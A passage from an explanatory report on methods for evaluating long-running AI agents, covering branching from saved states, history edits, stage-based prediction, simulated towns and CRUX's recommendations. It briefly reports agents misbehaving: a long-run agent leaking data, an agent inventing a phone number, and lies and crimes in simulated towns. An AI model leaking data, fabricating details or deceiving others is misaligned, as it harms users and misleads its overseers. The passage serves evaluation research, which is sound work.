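| Step 7,900, with everything kept | 24 | 12% | 8–17% |
| Step 100 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1–3% |
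| Step 7,900, with stored notes removed | 3 | 1.5% | 0.5–4% |

The 24 failures show that the leak happens about one time in eight from step 7,900, so it was neither a freak event nor inevitable.

The later copies failed more often than the copies from step 100, which had a single failure. This shows that the agent's state or situation matters, because both groups had the same number of steps in which to fail. It is direct evidence that the hazard changes during a run, which METR's pooled curve can't provide. However, the files, the messages and the work in front of the agent also differ between the two points, so the evaluator should give both groups the same task if possible.

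Removing the notes cuts the failures from 24 to 3, so most of them depend on the notes. But an agent without notes might also leak less because it gets less done, so the evaluator should check that these copies still complete their work. The evaluator can also give the late notes to the copies at step 100. If those copies start to leak data, the notes can cause the failure without the rest of the later state.

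However, all 600 continuations come from one long run, which the evaluator chose because it failed, so the 12% failure rate applies only to that run's history. If one long run in ten reaches a similar state, about 1.2% of runs would fail this way at that stage. Estimating the rate across long runs would require saved states from more of them, including runs that went well.

Branching is also fairly cheap. The 600 continuations take 120,000 steps, as many as 15 complete runs to step 8,000.

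### Published uses of branching

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, come close to this design, although their runs lasted at most 100 steps. They restarted coding agents from many points in failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. At each point they estimated

V(hₜ) = the probability of success if the agent continues from history hₜ with its remaining steps

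If V(hₜ) is the agent's chance of success after step t, the drop at that step is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). Over a failed run, the drops add up to the agent's original chance of success. The loss can come from one step or from several. If the chance falls from 60% to 55%, then to 10% and then to zero, the second step accounts for 45 of the 60 points lost.

For their main agent, Shen and colleagues started with regularly spaced points and ran eight continuations from each. They added more wherever the estimate fell sharply, to locate the drop more precisely. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run. They also asked four language models to read the transcripts and name the first mistake. Only 7 of 188 answers matched the decisive step, the one with the largest drop.

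The decisive step is uncertain in many runs, because larger samples confirmed both ends of the final interval in only 13 of 47. But other evidence suggests that the named steps mattered little. Of the 95 that Shen and colleagues tested closely, only 4 lowered the chance of success by 20 points or more. Restarting the agent when a fresh attempt had become worth more than continuing raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a step that a model had named didn't help. An explanation based only on reading a log should therefore be treated as a guess until somebody tests it.

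Restoring a state is difficult. Shen and colleagues could rebuild only 74% of the recorded runs they tried, because some programs print different values each time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a less visible problem in an environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and continued from each with a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

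The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools would fail. Saving it too removed every difference. The final scores were the same throughout, so an evaluator who checked only scores would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want evaluators to include copies with an unedited history and to report how closely these match the original run.

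They also list four ways of changing the history that an agent sees:

- repair its errors;
- attribute the same words to a different source, such as a user instead of the agent itself;
- replace it with harmless material of the same length;
- insert an error that never happened.

Editing a model's interaction history can greatly change its behavior. In one experiment, researchers replaced most of an 80-round history of a cooperation game with invented records of cooperation, and one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.

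Editing an agent's history doesn't undo its effects on the world. If an evaluator deletes a note about a promised refund, the agent no longer knows about the promise, but the customer still expects the money. To measure the full effect of the promise, the evaluator has to branch the run before the agent makes it.

Other researchers change a single step. *ReplayRCA* (2026) swaps one action, lets the agent continue, and compares the results with those from copies that repeat the original action. Without this comparison, an evaluator could mistake a lucky second attempt for an effect of the swap. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) also changes a step and reruns what follows, and argues that an agent usually decides on a harmful action before the step that carries it out. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits only the context and compares the agent's next decision with and without the edit.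 Testing the effect of removing notes this way takes little compute, but it doesn't show what the agent would do later.

### Why live people and services cannot be saved

An evaluator can return a sandbox to an earlier point, such as step 7,900, but can't undo effects outside it, such as a customer having read an email. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services among the things a text history can't restore. The evaluator of the App Store agent could have saved the state of the agent's own computer, but not the state of Apple's review queue.

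Evaluators therefore have to simulate whatever they can't save. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, restores the state just after a mistake and has a simulated user respond, because a recorded reply might not fit what the agent now says. To test coding agents, OpenAI took 120,000 recorded sessions by its employees' agents and had another language model simulate the tools, because rerunning commands on live systems would have been difficult and possibly dangerous. It gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool responses. With these, a judge did little better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones.

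A simulated response can be believable and still differ from the one the real person or service would have given. After many simulated exchanges, a continuation may be realistic throughout and still reach an outcome that the real run would never have reached.

### Predicting a long run from its stages

Peng and colleagues use short tests to estimate how well an agent should do on a long task if nothing gets worse along the way. They divide the task into stages, start the agent at each stage with the earlier work already complete, and measure its success rate q. For a task that needs every stage, the expected success rate is

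P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

They then run the whole task from beginning to end and calculate what they call the horizon residual:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

In their example, an agent has an 80% chance of making each of four repairs, so it should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. Compounding explains the fall from 80% to 41% but not the fall from 41% to 10%. A residual near zero means the long run went about as well as predicted from the short tests, and a negative one means it went better, perhaps because the agent could recover from mistakes.

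A small number of long runs gives only a rough estimate of the residual. If the 10% came from one success in ten runs, an agent with a true success rate of 41% would still get one success or none about 4% of the time.

ChainSWE, a coding benchmark that Peng and colleagues cite, suggests that real gaps exist. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% of the same bugs when they had to build on their own earlier changes. The state of the code seems to have made the difference. The residual alone can't identify a cause, so Peng and colleagues recommend resetting, shortening or repairing the history to see whether the gap closes. The result also depends on the starting points of the short tests, because telling the agent the goal of each stage gives it information it might have lost during a long run.

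### Predicting a long run from its first week

If the first few days of a run predicted the rest, evaluators could stop most long runs early. Akkil and colleagues conclude that early prediction looks tractable because Emergence World's five towns diverged visibly within the first week. They present it as a target for research and haven't tested a predictor.

The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns had died out by the end of the first week, so their first-week data already includes the outcome. Early signs in the other towns could also mislead, since the Gemini town's many crimes led to no deaths and the Claude town's first recorded lies came on the tenth day.

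Five towns are also far too few to establish a predictor. A researcher might look for an early sign that a town will keep all ten agents, as two of the five did. There are ten ways to choose two towns out of five, so a meaningless measure that singles out two towns has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right pair. If the researcher tries 30 unrelated measures of this kind, there is a 96% chance that at least one will pick it. Each town also had a different population, so a sign might only identify which models a town had, without adding any information about its future.

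A proper test would need many runs of each population, some ending well and some badly. The researcher would choose the warning sign, the cut-off day and the outcome to predict before looking at the results. The test should leave out towns that have already collapsed by the cut-off and use towns that were not used to develop the rule, including some with new models. It should also count false alarms and compare the rule with a guess based only on which models are in the town.

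A rule that caught 27 of 30 collapses would have a detection rate between about 74% and 97%. If one town in five collapses, the researcher would need about 150 towns to see 30 collapses. Simulated towns would have to become much cheaper to run before anyone could do this.

### Long runs under experimental control

Long runs can include some of the controls of a short test. The simplest control is to run the same world several times and report every result. Emergence World also lets an evaluator switch off the live news, weather and internet access, so only the models' randomness varies between runs. This makes the runs easier to compare but less like a real deployment.

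An evaluator can also remove part of the agents' memory. In Emergence World, for example, one could erase the agents' relationship lists in half of the towns on the seventh day and see whether old feuds continue.

Evaluators can also introduce planned shocks. Akkil and colleagues say their platform can introduce a rogue agent, a phishing attack or a sudden shortage. Because the evaluator chooses when the shock happens, its effects are easier to identify, provided several towns receive the shock and several don't. The evaluator can then measure whether the damage spreads and how long the town takes to recover. The published 15-day study compared only different models, not towns with and without shocks.

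In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a persistent world with more of these controls. Fourteen agents, each with a different model, entered a new survival game together and played for seven hours. They had the same scaffold and instructions, no web search and no human help. The version of the world stayed fixed, and scores came from the game's own records, so an agent couldn't raise its score by claiming success.

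Early progress predicted little about later success in this world. Twelve of the 14 agents completed at least nine of the ten introductory lessons, but only five finished a shelter and two defeated a major enemy. Because nearly every agent did well on the lessons, the results could hardly have distinguished stronger agents from weaker ones.

Two of the five agents that finished a shelter, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, didn't fit a lock to the door, although the lock's instructions were on the same page as the shelter's. They moved on when the game's counter showed 37 of 37 parts complete. A short test could start agents with 36 parts in place and vary whether the counter includes the lock. If agents skip the lock only when the counter leaves it out, the counter is probably the cause. If they fit it in both versions, something about the long build may have made them forget.

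ASIWorld's controls don't make up for having only one run. The five highest overall scores ranged from 44.8 to 48.7, too close for one run to rank those five agents reliably. All 14 agents shared a world, so one agent's choices could affect another's opportunities. Lin and colleagues say repeated runs are still necessary.

### CRUX's recommendations

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), the project behind the App Store run, has six recommendations for open-world evaluations:

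- State what the run measures and what would follow from success. Carlini's C compiler impressed people who compared it with what earlier agents could do and disappointed those who expected production-quality software.
- Record when, why and how people step in. Counting steps that Apple's rules reserve for a person, the App Store run had five interventions, but the researchers attribute only one to a weakness of the agent. They acknowledge that treating a crash of the scaffold as an outside problem was a judgement call.
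- Analyse the logs and publish them.
- Monitor the run as it happens, for example with a second agent that flags anything unusual. Nobody noticed the invented phone number until a later review.
- Do a practice run first, to find faults in the scaffold and the scoring.
- Report the cost, so that readers can judge whether a larger budget would have helped.

Kapoor and colleagues call these recommendations preliminary. An evaluator who plans to follow up with short tests should also save the complete state at regular intervals, because a log often contains too little information to restart the agent.

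### Which design answers which question

| Question | Suitable design | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can this failure happen at all? | A long open-ended run with close reading of the logs | How often it happens, and why |
| How often does a known failure occur in a known situation? | Many short tests of that situation | How often agents get into that situation |
| Does the risk grow as state builds up? | Equally long continuations from early and late saved states, with the same task | Which part of the state matters |
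| Do stored notes cause the failure? | Continuations with the notes kept, removed and replaced | Whether other histories have the same effect |
| Do other agents change a model's behaviour? | Several models in the same sets of surroundings, with repeated worlds | Whether the effect extends to new surroundings |
| Does a long task add difficulties beyond its stages? | Stage tests that predict the result, followed by complete runs | What causes any gap |
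| Can early signs predict the outcome? | Many complete runs, with the rule fixed in advance | Whether the rule works for later models |
| Did a repair work? | Repeated replays with and without the repair, using incidents held back from its design | Whether it holds over a new long run |
| How will a new model behave in ordinary use? | Replies to recent real conversations, followed by limited, monitored use | Very rare failures, and changes in how people use the model |
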